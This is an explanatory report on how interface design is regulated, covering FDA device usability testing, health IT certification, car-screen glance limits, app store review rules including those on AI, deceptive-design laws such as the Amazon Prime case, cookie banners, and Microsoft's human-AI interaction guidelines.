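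There is no maximum number of errors, but the results should show none that could cause serious harm and that a better design could prevent or reduce. If serious errors persist, the manufacturer must argue that further improvement is impossible or impractical and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Two reviewers could disagree about such an argument, as usability experts do about which problems an interface has. The European screen directive leaves similar judgements to a workplace inspector, who has to build a case against an employer. For medical devices, the manufacturer has to make the case with evidence from its own tests, and it cannot sell a device that needs approval until it succeeds.

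Companies can also reduce the uncertainty by asking FDA whether the methods in a draft test plan are acceptable. Device makers therefore have less reason than Domino's had to complain that the rules are unclear.

All this costs money. FDA says many manufacturers have found that early testing spares them costly changes after launch, though it gives no figures.

### Which results the regulator sees

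FDA does not ask for a new validation test with every application. In May 2026 it issued guidance on what to submit, which it began to apply on 1 August. Its staff explained the new system at a July event, transcribed as FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). They gave these examples:

| Product or change | Effect on users | What the manufacturer submits |
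|---|---|---|
| Improved detection algorithm in software that finds gastrointestinal lesions | None, since the interface stays the same | A conclusion and short summary |
| Larger reservoir for an implanted infusion pump | New labels and software, but no effect on critical tasks | An explanation of why no new test is needed |
| New single-use blood lancet | Critical tasks, but a simple design much like existing ones | An explanation of why no new test is needed |
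| Colour touchscreen for programming the infusion pump | Changes to critical tasks, on a complex interface with a history of errors | A full report with a new validation test |

The manufacturer decides which category its product belongs in. As with accessibility conformance reports, a company might judge its own product too kindly, but FDA reads the company's explanation before the product goes on sale and can ask for more. FDA's staff confirmed that the same standard of validation testing applies to every category, including those that let a company submit less.

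The lesion software is the least convincing of the examples. If the new algorithm finds more lesions, doctors may come to rely on it and look less carefully themselves, even though the interface is unchanged. FDA asks about changes to the interface, users, uses, setting, training and labelling, so a manufacturer can change how well the software performs without a new test of how doctors work with it. Other parts of the review may examine the algorithm's accuracy, but testing accuracy alone would not show whether doctors had become less careful.

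### Health record software

Doctors and nurses also depend on electronic health records, where a confusing screen can lead them to order the wrong drug. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies this software. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) describes the certification programme as voluntary. But Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's programmes for sharing health data, so developers that want to sell to hospitals have a strong reason to get certified.

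One of the criteria, "safety-enhanced design", deals with usability and has required summative testing, which means testing a finished design with users, much like FDA's validation test. ONC came close to abolishing it in December 2025, when it proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Overview Presentation* (2026) lists safety-enhanced design among those to be removed, along with the criteria on quality management and accessibility-centred design.

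The final rule, known as HTI-5, came out on 26 October 2026 and was less drastic. It removes 14 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The usability criterion apparently survived. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ONC kept its baseline requirements for usability. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that cites Pennic's article on this point, adds that developers will now attest to safety-enhanced design instead of proving it with laboratory tests.

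If Gayed is right, the criterion remains in name but loses much of its value. Developers may well keep testing, and their attestations can be honest, but a hospital comparing two products would have only each developer's word, much as a federal agency does when it reads a supplier's conformance report.

HTI-5 went further on AI by abolishing two requirements. From January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic, these included who built and funded it, what data it learned from, how well it performed and its known limits. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. Most of the new rule's provisions take effect on 28 December 2026.

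ONC said it had not seen benefits that justified the cost, and that the duties affected a fairly small group of developers. It also concluded that busy clinicians made little use of the information. Gayed agrees, and describes the result as paying engineers to build a screen that nobody read. The health department puts the savings from all the rule's changes together at $1.55 billion, so that figure does not show what the AI duties cost.

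Clinicians ignored the information, which is a good reason to take it off their screens but a weaker reason to stop requiring it altogether. A doctor treating a patient with suspected sepsis has no time to study how the developer trained the alert. The people who choose a hospital's software have more time, and they might want to know, for example, whether the developer tested the alert on patients like theirs. ONC could have let developers supply the same facts in a document for buyers, which would have been cheaper than building and maintaining a screen.

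The office's decision on privacy and security is also hard to reconcile with its decision on AI. It had planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after healthcare providers objected that they would have to check the features themselves. Gayed reports that small and rural providers worried most because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract. They are unlikely to have much more power when they ask a large software company how its sepsis alert performs. Gayed argues that buyers can't easily verify security themselves, whereas the way a company explains its AI is a design choice that the market can judge. But buyers can't easily verify an alert's accuracy either, especially without the developer's figures. FDA's rules and anti-discrimination law still apply to some of these tools.

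### Glance limits for car screens

In April 2013, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency for road safety, issued guidelines that set a numerical test for the screens and controls manufacturers build into cars. According to Canadian Underwriter's *U.S. government publishes guidelines to curb distracted driving* (2013), a task should not take the driver's eyes off the road for more than two seconds at a time, or 12 seconds in total. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels about 54 metres in two seconds and about 320 metres in 12.

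To apply the limits, a tester measures where drivers look while they perform a task and compares the glances with the acceptance criteria. If the task fails, the car should block it during driving, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. The guidelines also recommend blocking some inherently distracting tasks regardless of test results.

Suppose a driver enters a destination on three different screens, and take the two limits at face value:

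| Screen | Glances | Total time looking away | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 of 1.5 seconds | 9 seconds | Meets both limits |
| Second | 10 of 1.5 seconds | 15 seconds | Exceeds the total |
| Third | 3 of 3 seconds | 9 seconds | Exceeds the limit for one glance |

The first and third screens take the driver's eyes off the road for the same total time, but the third requires longer glances, during which a car ahead might brake. The limits are performance requirements, so they apply equally to buttons, menus and touchscreens.

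NHTSA had decided beforehand that the guidelines would be voluntary, so their status was not a result of being too vague to enforce. According to NHTSA (2014), two of the agency's earlier plans, including a 2012 "blueprint" for ending distracted driving, had already called for "nonbinding, voluntary guidelines". NHTSA (2013) describes their purpose as discouraging manufacturers from introducing excessively distracting devices. The agency said it was trying to balance safety with the innovation consumers want, according to Autoblog (2013).

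There were reasons to be cautious about strict limits on car screens. The crash research accompanying the guidelines was largely about phones. Autoblog reports that using a hand-held phone potentially tripled the risk of a crash, and that texting doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. These findings make it plausible that a demanding car screen is dangerous too, since it also takes the driver's eyes off the road, but they do not measure that danger. Strict limits could also backfire if drivers who find the car's navigation locked pick up their phones instead. NHTSA planned to cover portable devices in a second phase, which it proposed in December 2016, again as guidelines (NHTSA, 2016).

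This caution left NHTSA with no means of making manufacturers comply. A company can skip the test, or it can test its navigation screen, find that drivers look away for 15 seconds, and sell the car unchanged. FDA's test is much less exact and would be harder to enforce, with no limit on the number of errors and plenty of room for argument. But FDA's reviewers can keep a pump off the market, so its maker has to take their objections seriously.

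NHTSA was considering adding the guidelines to its New Car Assessment Program, which awards cars up to five stars for safety, Autoblog reported, citing *Automotive News*. This would not have banned any car, but it would have given manufacturers that wanted five stars a commercial reason to shorten the glances their screens required. Buyers could have compared cars without understanding the test.

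A rating's effect on screen design depends on how much the screen counts towards it. If the interface were worth five points out of 100 and a car needed 80 for five stars, a manufacturer could ignore the glance limits and make up the points on crash protection. The agency could prevent this by making the limits a condition of the top rating. Even then, the rating would matter only to manufacturers whose customers check ratings before they buy.

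## App store rules: interface guidelines enforced by contract

Apple can keep an iPhone app out of its App Store because the interface is poor, whereas NHTSA's glance limits cannot keep a car off the market. In most countries, developers have no other practical way to offer an iPhone app to the public, so they accept Apple's rules by contract. No legislature or standards body has to approve those rules. Google reviews apps for its store, Google Play, in a similar way.

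### Which design advice became compulsory

Most of Apple's interface advice is still optional. Apple's *Human Interface Guidelines*, which began as a book in 1987, now cover subjects from menus to machine learning, and Apple presents them as "guidance and best practices". Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, despite their name, are conditions an app must meet to be approved for the App Store. Apple calls the rules in their design section "minimum standards for approval".

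Apple's review rules make some of the optional advice mandatory. An app that uses Apple Pay must use its branding and interface elements as the *Human Interface Guidelines* describe. This is a private form of incorporation by reference, except that Apple doesn't name a version, so it can change the requirement by editing the advice. An app must also explain why it uses someone's location, but the *Human Interface Guidelines* advice on how to explain this is optional.

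The table shows these rules and some others that affect interfaces. The last column shows whether each rule also applies to apps that developers distribute outside the App Store in the European Union.

| Subject | What the review rule requires | Applies outside the store? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Pay | Use its branding and interface elements correctly | Yes |
| Location | Explain the purpose and obtain consent | Yes |
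| Activity rings (circles that show daily movement) | Do not imitate Apple's own display of this data | Yes |
| Standard controls | Do not alter or disable the volume switch or other built-in interface elements | Yes |
| Ads that interrupt the app | Provide visible close or skip buttons, large enough to use easily | Yes |
| Requests for a review | Use Apple's own prompt, not a custom one | No |
| General quality | Offer more than a repackaged website | No |

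Most of the rules that apply everywhere are fairly specific, although they give no measurement for "large enough". The broad demand for quality applies only in Apple's own store. *App Review*, Apple's advice page for developers, also lists a "substandard user interface" among common problems and tells developers to follow the design guides. This is the only listed problem without a numbered rule, so developers can't tell which parts of the design advice they could be rejected for ignoring.

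Apple has been more cautious about accessibility. Its review rules have no equivalent of WCAG's success criteria. In 2025 it introduced accessibility labels for App Store listings, where developers can state whether an app supports features such as larger text or Apple's screen reader. The labels were voluntary at launch, so a missing label could mean that the app has no such features or that the developer never filled in the form. Like accessibility conformance reports, the labels rely on the supplier's own claims. A false label would presumably break Apple's separate rule that app listings must be accurate.

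### One app's path through review

A developer submits an app through Apple's website with screenshots, a link to its privacy policy and, if the app needs an account, a login for the reviewer. Apple uses both people and AI to examine submissions, according to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026). Apple says it reviews 90 percent of submissions within 24 hours. According to Choicely's *How Long Does App Review Take?* (2026), Google Play publishes no target review time and warns that some accounts may wait a week or longer.

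If an app fails review, the reviewer cites the rules it broke. In early 2026, Apple repeatedly rejected Tenkobo, an app that used Google's Gemini AI model for a paid feature. *iOS App Review*, a post by its developer on Apple's forum, reproduces the rejection notice. The reviewer cited two privacy rules because the app appeared to send personal data to an outside AI service without a clear explanation or the user's permission. To pass, the app had to say what data it would send and to whom, and ask permission first. Its privacy policy had to describe how it collected and used data, and confirm that any recipient would protect the data equally well.

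The developer had already added disclosures and consent settings, but kept receiving the same objection. The team sent pictures as proof and answered the latest rejection with a video. In a second post, *Help! App Review Stuck*, the developer complained of having to guess "how much is too much" and feared the company could go bankrupt. Apple replied that it was investigating the appeal. After the reviewers gave detailed feedback, the developer met the requirements and called the process "a blessing in disguise". The team planned to make similar improvements to its Android app, which had been available for about six weeks.

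So the review improved the product, even on a platform Apple doesn't control. But the notice didn't identify which screen fell short, and a clearer first rejection might have led to the same improvements without the panic.

Developers can also book a 30-minute video meeting with the review team. If they still disagree, they can appeal to Apple's App Review Board, once for each rejected submission, giving specific reasons why the app complies.

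### How often Apple rejects apps for design

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* counts 9,100,620 submissions that year, of which Apple rejected 2,093,244, or 23 percent. It rejected 415,532 under the design section, about a fifth of rejected submissions and 4.6 percent of all submissions. The performance section, which covers crashes and incomplete apps, accounted for 65 percent of rejected submissions. One submission can break rules in several sections, so the shares for all sections add up to more than 100 percent.

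The design figure overstates how often Apple objects to an interface, because it also includes rejections of copycats, spam and apps with too little functionality, which Apple does not report separately. The number of excluded apps is also lower than the two million rejections, because developers can submit the same app many times. Apple approved 387,087 submissions after an earlier rejection.

Apple also removes apps it has already accepted. It cited its general design rule for 72,271 removals in 2025, second only to fraud, and attributed them to a continuing clean-up of outdated apps. Developers appealed against 26,305 removals of all kinds, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6 percent. Apple's explanation is that most of these apps were illegal or fraudulent, which is plausible but can't be checked from the published totals. Developers have these totals only because Apple promised annual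 reports after a 2021 class-action settlement, according to Gizchina's *App Store 2024*.

### Rules for apps that use AI

The AI wording that held up Tenkobo was about three months old at the time. Apple added it on 13 November 2025, according to PPC Land's *Apple tightens App Store age controls and data sharing disclosure*. The change extended an existing data-sharing rule to require developers to disclose when they share personal data with "third-party AI" and to get explicit permission first.

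The duty depends on who runs the AI model. QAwerk's *Apple App Store AI Data Sharing Guidelines*, a guide from a software testing company, advises that any outside model that receives user data counts, even a small one inside third-party code. A company that runs the model behind its own chatbot is not sharing data with a third party, so it need not give this notice, though Apple's general consent rules still apply. The rule protects privacy, and users learn only incidentally from the notice that they are dealing with an AI system.

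Apple also makes developers responsible for the chatbots in their apps. An app must be able to filter objectionable material from these chatbots, let users report it, and restrict younger users' access to anything that exceeds the app's age rating. According to QAwerk, Apple has reminded developers since July 2025 to consider chatbots when they set that rating.

Google Play announced its first separate policy on generative AI in October 2023, according to 9to5Google's *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report* (2023). The current version, Google's *AI-Generated Content*, requires apps that generate content to let users report offensive material without leaving the app. It covers apps with a chatbot as a central feature and apps that generate images or imitate real people's voices. Google exempts some limited uses, such as an email program that suggests drafts. Google (2024)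 warned developers that it may reject or remove apps that break the policy.

A reviewer can check for a reporting button in a minute. The same policy makes developers responsible for preventing harmful output, such as sexual deepfakes or recordings that help scammers. This is much harder to verify, because a chatbot that responds safely to 50 test prompts may produce harmful output on the next one.

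### Speed and consistency

Apple enforced its AI wording within about three months, while the Access Board took more than ten years to revise the Section 508 standards. Its rules reach a large public through the App Store, which operates in 175 countries and regions and has about 893 million visitors in an average week. Because reviewers see an app before its users do, Apple can act before anyone is harmed or files a lawsuit.

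Apple can change its rules so quickly partly because it doesn't have to consult anyone. It warns developers that new apps "may result in new rules at any time". On offensive content, it quotes a judge's remark, "I'll know it when I see it", which the ISO/IEC drafting rules would not allow as a requirement.

In June 2026 Apple rewrote its rule on overcrowded categories, such as flashlight apps. It replaced the requirement for a "unique, high-quality experience" with one for something "meaningfully different or improved". MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) describes the new rule as clearer. The new rule gives more detail about which apps Apple dislikes, but two reviewers could still disagree about whether another flashlight app was an improvement.

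Apple's treatment of AI coding apps shows how unpredictable enforcement can be. Apple forbids apps to download or run code that changes their features, because such code could turn an app into something else after it passes review. An app called Anything, which lets people create other apps by describing them, entered the store in November 2025. According to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026), Apple blocked its updates from December, removed it on 26 March 2026 and had restored it by 3 April. 9to5Mac reports that Apple then removed it again. According to Gadget Hacks, the second objection was to how Anything marketed itself, and Replit, a competitor under the same rule, spent four months in negotiation.

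Apple's reason for the rule is sound, but it was equally sound in November, when Apple approved the app. Similar complaints appear on Apple's own forum. In *Questions about App Review Board*, a developer says Apple banned a feature, later approved it and then rejected it again while competitors kept theirs. Such posts can't show how common the problem is, because developers whose apps pass smoothly have little reason to write one. But *The United Kingdom Competition and Markets Authority Demurs from Imposing Conduct Requirements*, by the law firm Steptoe, reports that many UK businesses have also called app review unclear and inconsistent. Apple says that it aims to apply the rules fairly and consistently but "nobody's perfect", and that developers can appeal.

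### The owner's interests and competition law

Apple's reviewers enforce rules that protect Apple's income as well as rules that protect users. Apps that sell digital features must generally use Apple's payment system, which earns Apple a commission. Some rules plausibly do both. For example, requiring consistent Apple Pay buttons helps people recognise a payment method they trust and also promotes Apple Pay.

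The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) sets out commitments that Apple and Google offered in February in *Improving the way Apple and Google deliver app store services* (2026). The commitments include fair and objective app reviews, clear explanations of rejections, and no discrimination against apps that compete with the companies' own. Google's *An update on the CMA's assessment of our mobile ecosystem* (2026) maintains that its practices are already "fair, objective, and transparent". Apple told the press that it faces "fierce competition in every market".

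The commitments are voluntary, and PPC Land's *UK watchdog lets Apple and Google write their own rulebook* objects that they leave the companies wide discretion over which apps to approve. However, Apple must report figures on its reviews to the CMA, which says it would move swiftly to impose formal requirements if the commitments fail. That gives developers more than they had before, though the regulator would judge how Apple reviews apps, not whether its design rules are good.

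The European Union has gone further by giving developers ways to reach customers outside the store. Its Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on the largest platforms, and in 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for breaking it. The Star's *EU 'welcomes' Apple steps to comply with digital rules* (2026) reports that Apple has appealed. In August 2026 Apple announced new EU terms, which took effect on 1 October. Apple (2026) says that more companies can now run rival app stores or offer apps from their own websites, and that it takes 5 percent of digital sales in those apps. In Apple's own store, the standard rate for apps that use its payment system is 26 percent, though most developers pay 15 percent.

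The Commission welcomed the terms. The legal commentary Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* criticises it for settling for a compromise.

Apple still inspects apps that bypass its store, in a process called Notarization. It argues that nobody supervises apps distributed from websites, so a dishonest developer could harm users for a long time before anyone noticed. This is a good reason to scan for malware and perhaps to require consent before an app sends data to an outside AI service. Apple describes Notarization as a baseline review for basic functionality and "serious threats", but it also covers how an app draws its activity rings, which Apple's argument does little to justify.

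Apple and Google's app reviewers don't control what people use in a browser, so a company can offer a chatbot on a website without the reporting button that Google Play requires or the notice about third-party AI that Apple requires. Apple itself recommends "the open Internet" to developers who dislike its rules. According to MacRumors, Apple has threatened to remove the AI chatbot Grok from its store under its rules on user-generated content. Removal would have stopped new iPhone downloads, but people could have kept using Grok on its website.

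## Deceptive interface design: from a designer's catalogue to legal prohibition

App store rules do not apply to websites, but laws on deceptive design do. Deceptive design, also known as dark patterns, is interface design that steers people into choices they did not intend, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and six to cancel. The idea appeared in a designer's blog post in 2010 and in a Californian statute by 2020. Lawmakers mostly banned designs based on their effect on people's choices rather than listing forbidden features. This makes the laws hard to evade but also hard for designers to apply.

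### The catalogue and the classifications

Most bad design comes from laziness or mistakes, but some is carefully crafted, with a good knowledge of psychology, to trick people. In *Dark Patterns* (2010), Harry Brignull, a user experience researcher with a doctorate in cognitive science, asked fellow designers for examples of such tricks, which he published on a website and gave memorable names. A "roach motel" is easy to get into and hard to leave, and "sneak into basket" adds an item the customer never chose. The website, now called Deceptive Patterns, also aims to tell designers which laws a trick breaks and what fines other companies have paid, so that they can show their employers.

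In 2018 Colin Gray and colleagues sorted the examples into five types: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, forced action, and interface interference (for example, printing the option to decline in pale text). Later surveys of apps and cookie notices used the same types, according to *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022). But *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) reviewed the academic literature and found no agreed definition. Researchers disagreed about whether the designer's intention mattered, or only the result for the user. Legislators therefore had many examples to draw on but no agreed test for what counted as a dark pattern.

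### How common the designs are and how well they work

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) used a crawler to put products in the basket on about 11,000 English-language shopping sites and collect text for the researchers to inspect. They found 1,818 instances of deceptive design on 1,254 sites, or about 11.1 percent. Some were lies, such as countdown timers that restarted when the offer supposedly ended. The crawler read only text and never tried to cancel a subscription, so the true share was probably higher.

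A 2022 study for the European Commission found deceptive design on 97 percent of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. Much of the gap between studies must come from what each one examined and what it counted as deceptive. A definition so loose that it covers nearly every popular website is difficult to use as the basis for a ban.

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested how well dark patterns work on a large sample of American adults, weighted to match the census. Respondents spent ten minutes answering questions about themselves, then saw one of three versions of an offer for a data protection and credit monitoring service. They believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers took no payment and told them the truth afterwards.

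| Version | What respondents saw | Share who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Control | "Accept" and "Decline" | 11.3% |
| Mild | "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", with the refusal on a later screen | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | The mild version, then more screens with a forced wait, and a confusing final question | 41.9% |

University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes the aggressive version as more than four times as effective as the control, but the ratio from these percentages is about 3.7. The aggressive version made people angry, while the mild one provoked little backlash and worked best on people with less education. A company that wants to keep its customers would therefore choose the mild version, which a regulator would also find harder to call unlawful.

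### Banning an effect

The table summarises three laws already in force.

| Law | When a design is unlawful | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| California's privacy law | It substantially impairs people's autonomy or choice, in which case any consent it obtains is invalid | Businesses that the privacy law covers |
| Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act | It deceives or manipulates users, or materially distorts their ability to make free and informed decisions | Online platforms, except small ones |
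| Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act | It is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, or causes substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that no greater benefit outweighs | Most businesses |

All three would cover tricks invented after the legislature voted. Amazon, for example, once made customers declining its Prime subscription press a button that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". A law about effects can cover this button because the wording may lead people to think they are turning down free delivery rather than a paid membership. A law that listed pre-ticked boxes and fake timers would not have covered it.

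The drawback is that designers cannot tell in advance where the limit lies. Anyone can calculate that grey #777777 text on white falls short of WCAG's minimum contrast ratio, but no formula shows when a pale "Decline" link starts to "materially distort" a decision. An experiment like Luguri and Strahilevitz's could help, and large websites routinely run similar comparisons. But suppose a new sign-up page raises acceptance from 11 to 14 percent. A court would still have to decide which page was neutral, whether three percentage points were too many, and why acceptance rose, since a clearer explanation of the service could have the same effect as a trick.

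California's regulations address part of this problem by adding a symmetry rule. The more private choice must not take longer or be harder to make than the less private one, so a banner that offers only "Accept All" and "More Information" fails. An inspector can check this by counting steps. In March 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Honda about $632,500, partly because its cookie tool took two steps to refuse advertising cookies and one to allow them again.

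Article 25 has no such detail. Its ban is 52 words long in English and excludes practices already covered by EU consumer law or data protection law. Lawyers disagree about what "covered" means. On one reading, Article 25 mainly protects the businesses that use a platform and does almost nothing for consumers, because consumer law already governs how companies sell to them. The Commission nevertheless applied it to X in December 2025, in a decision that fined the company €120 million for several breaches. X had sold the blue tick, which once meant that it had verified an account, without checking who the buyers were. This was an easy case under Article 25, because the badge implied something that was often false. A design that pushes people towards an option without giving them false information would be a harder case.

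### Amazon Prime and the lost cancellation rule

In June 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it had signed up millions of people to Prime without their consent and deliberately made it hard to cancel. According to the complaint, a customer could join in one or two clicks, but cancelling took four pages and at least six clicks. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about a war. The FTC sued under Section 5 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law that requires online sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms, get informed consent and provide a simple way to cancel.

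The week before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking customers' billing details before it disclosed Prime's terms. That ruling depended on the order of the screens, which is easy to check. The jury was to decide whether the design had manipulated people, but Amazon settled before it could, on 25 September 2025, the second day of the trial. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) says the trial was to last 30 days.

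Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting guilt. The FTC estimated that the company's practices had affected 35 million people, so the refunds average about $43 each. Amazon must also provide a clear button for declining Prime, explain the price and renewal terms during sign-up, and let people cancel by the same method they used to join. An outside supervisor monitors the refunds.

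The case is strong evidence that a general law can change a very large company's interface, but weaker evidence that the law deters other companies. It took more than two years, and the FTC had internal documents in which staff called subscription selling "a bit of a shady world" and unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". Few companies leave such clear evidence, and few are big enough to justify that much effort by the FTC.

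In 2024 the FTC adopted a specific rule that would have made smaller cases easier. Known as "click to cancel", it required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up. The US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit struck it down in *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) on 8 July 2025, six days before its main provisions were due to take effect.

The court objected to the FTC's procedure. The FTC must publish a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits for any rule that would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. According to Morgan Lewis' *FTC's Click-to-Cancel Rule Vacated Ahead of Planned July 14 Effective Date* (2025), the judge who held the agency's hearings found that this rule would pass that threshold, but the FTC disagreed and skipped the analysis. The appeals court stressed that it did "not endorse the use of unfair and deceptive practices",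 according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC’s Click-to-Cancel Rule Vacated by Federal Appeals Court* (2025).

The decision brought back the FTC's 1973 rule, which covers only plans such as book-of-the-month clubs. On 11 March 2026 the agency restarted the rulemaking with a request for comments. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the agency published no draft text and asked whether a new rule was necessary. Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in May 2025 that winning judgments in court protects consumers more than spending years writing and defending a rule. The Amazon settlement supports that view for very large companies.

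Other governments have set their own rules without waiting for the FTC. Since 1 October 2026, New York City has required companies to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026), in *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). A company that sells nationally may find it simplest to build one cancellation page that satisfies the strictest local rule.

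### The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that combines a general ban with a list of designs that would be unlawful in all circumstances. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) notes that the general ban resembles Article 25 but would apply to every trader with an online interface, including a shop with its own website as well as platforms. *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (Euronews, 2026) counted ten designs in a leaked draft. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), they include false claims that stock is running low, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups.

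The list would restore some predictability, though more for some items than for others. An inspector can check a claim of "only two left" against the stock records. Nagging is harder to judge, because someone has to decide how many pop-ups are too many.

Because lists go out of date, the proposal would let the Commission add designs to this one without a new law. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) supports this power and argues that it should cover the proposal's whole blacklist, including offline practices. The power may face a legal challenge, since EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for Parliament and the member states. But it is a good answer to the problem that has left Section 508 on WCAG 2.0, as long as companies get reasonable notice of each addition.

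The proposal would also let the Commission itself investigate the largest cross-border cases and impose fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Companies would have to provide an easy way to cancel subscriptions online, and could not turn free trials into paid plans unless the customer actively agreed. The rules would also cover AI agents that act on people's behalf.

DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, argued a year before the proposal that Europe needed enforcement rather than another law. Its *Digital fairness* (2025) points out that existing consumer law rests on broad principles that can adapt to new tricks. This is true, but their breadth also makes each case slow to prove. The consumer organisation BEUC supports the proposal in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) because it would set clearer limits.

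Some critics think the measures do too little. The Commission estimates that they would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including wasted time, but Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that they still leave too much of the work to users. One measure would require services to let people switch off features that encourage compulsive use, which helps only those who find the setting. The DSA Observatory (2026) had argued in May that earlier laws addressed influences on particular choices but not the business incentives behind them. A company that earns more when people stay subscribed will keep looking for designs that are not yet prohibited.

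The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

### Cookie banners

EU law has required websites since 2009 to get consent before they store most cookies, the small files that can track people from site to site. Cookies that a service strictly needs, such as one that remembers a shopping basket, are exempt. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, tightened the meaning of consent. People must give it freely and by a clear action, and must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Neither law required or described a banner, so websites chose the design themselves, and many earned money from the tracking that a refusal would prevent.

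In 2020 Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular UK websites that used the leading consent tools. Only 11.8 percent met three minimum conditions drawn from European law: people had to act to give consent, refusing everything had to be as easy as accepting everything, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. These conditions were simple enough for software to check, so vague wording alone doesn't explain the low figure. Few regulators checked whether websites complied during the first years of the GDPR.

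In a small experiment with 40 people, the same researchers found that removing the "Reject" button from the banner's first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) ran a field experiment with a browser extension that randomly changed the banners people saw. Hiding the options behind an extra click had the largest effect, while changes to colour and emphasis had less. Both results support rules based on the number of clicks, like California's.

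Yet Farronato and colleagues found that people accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the banner had no deceptive design. Some may not mind tracking, but others probably press whatever closes the banner because they see so many each day. A website can therefore satisfy the symmetry rule and still collect consent that means very little. People may come to click through AI notices in the same way.

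Enforcement improved cookie banners. In January 2022 France's data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook, because refusing cookies on their sites took several clicks while accepting took one. Google added a "Reject all" button within months. Regulators might achieve more by targeting the companies that supply consent tools, since correcting one template can change the banner on thousands of websites.

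Newer reforms are meant to reduce the number of banners. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting people refuse with a single click and making sites wait at least six months before asking again for the same purpose. Browsers would eventually send people's choices to websites automatically, and most sites would have to respect them, with an exception for media companies. California already requires businesses to obey a similar signal, and from January 2027 browsers must let people in the state send one.

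A browser setting would replace hundreds of hurried decisions with one that people could take their time over. Its design would matter even more than a banner's, because few people change a default. Google makes the most widely used browser and earns most of its income from advertising, so regulators would need to check its version of the setting with particular care.

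## Human-AI interaction guidelines: content, testability and first use in standards and purchasing

By 2018, researchers and companies had published plenty of advice on designing AI products, but it was scattered across conference papers, company documents and magazine articles, much as advice on screen design had been in the 1970s. Microsoft, Google and Apple each published a collection in 2019. All three are voluntary, and some of the advice would be much easier to check than the rest.

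### Microsoft's 18 guidelines

For *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Amershi, Weld and colleagues, nearly all of them at Microsoft, grouped 168 recommendations from industry documents, articles and research papers into 35 concepts. They then discarded any that seemed too vague to design for ("build trust"), not specific to AI ("display output effectively") or too specific to one kind of product. They rejected "Establish that the bot is not human" as too specific, but legislatures have since taken up that advice more widely than any of the other recommendations.

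That left 20 guidelines. Eleven team members looked for examples of them in 13 products, merged some that overlapped and dropped others that they could not observe in an interface. They also required each guideline to start with a verb, run to about three to ten words and contain no conjunctions, so that a designer could tell whether a product applied or violated it. To avoid conjunctions, they split one guideline, on invoking, correcting and dismissing the AI, into three. The final list has 18 guidelines, with their wording slightly shortened here.

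| When they apply | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| At first | Make clear what the system can do; make clear how well it can do it |
| During use | Time services to the context; show relevant information; match social norms; mitigate social biases |
| When the AI is wrong | Support efficient invocation; support efficient dismissal; support efficient correction; limit services when in doubt; make clear why the system did what it did |
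| Over time | Remember recent interactions; learn from behaviour; update cautiously; encourage detailed feedback; convey the consequences of users' actions; provide global controls; notify users about changes |

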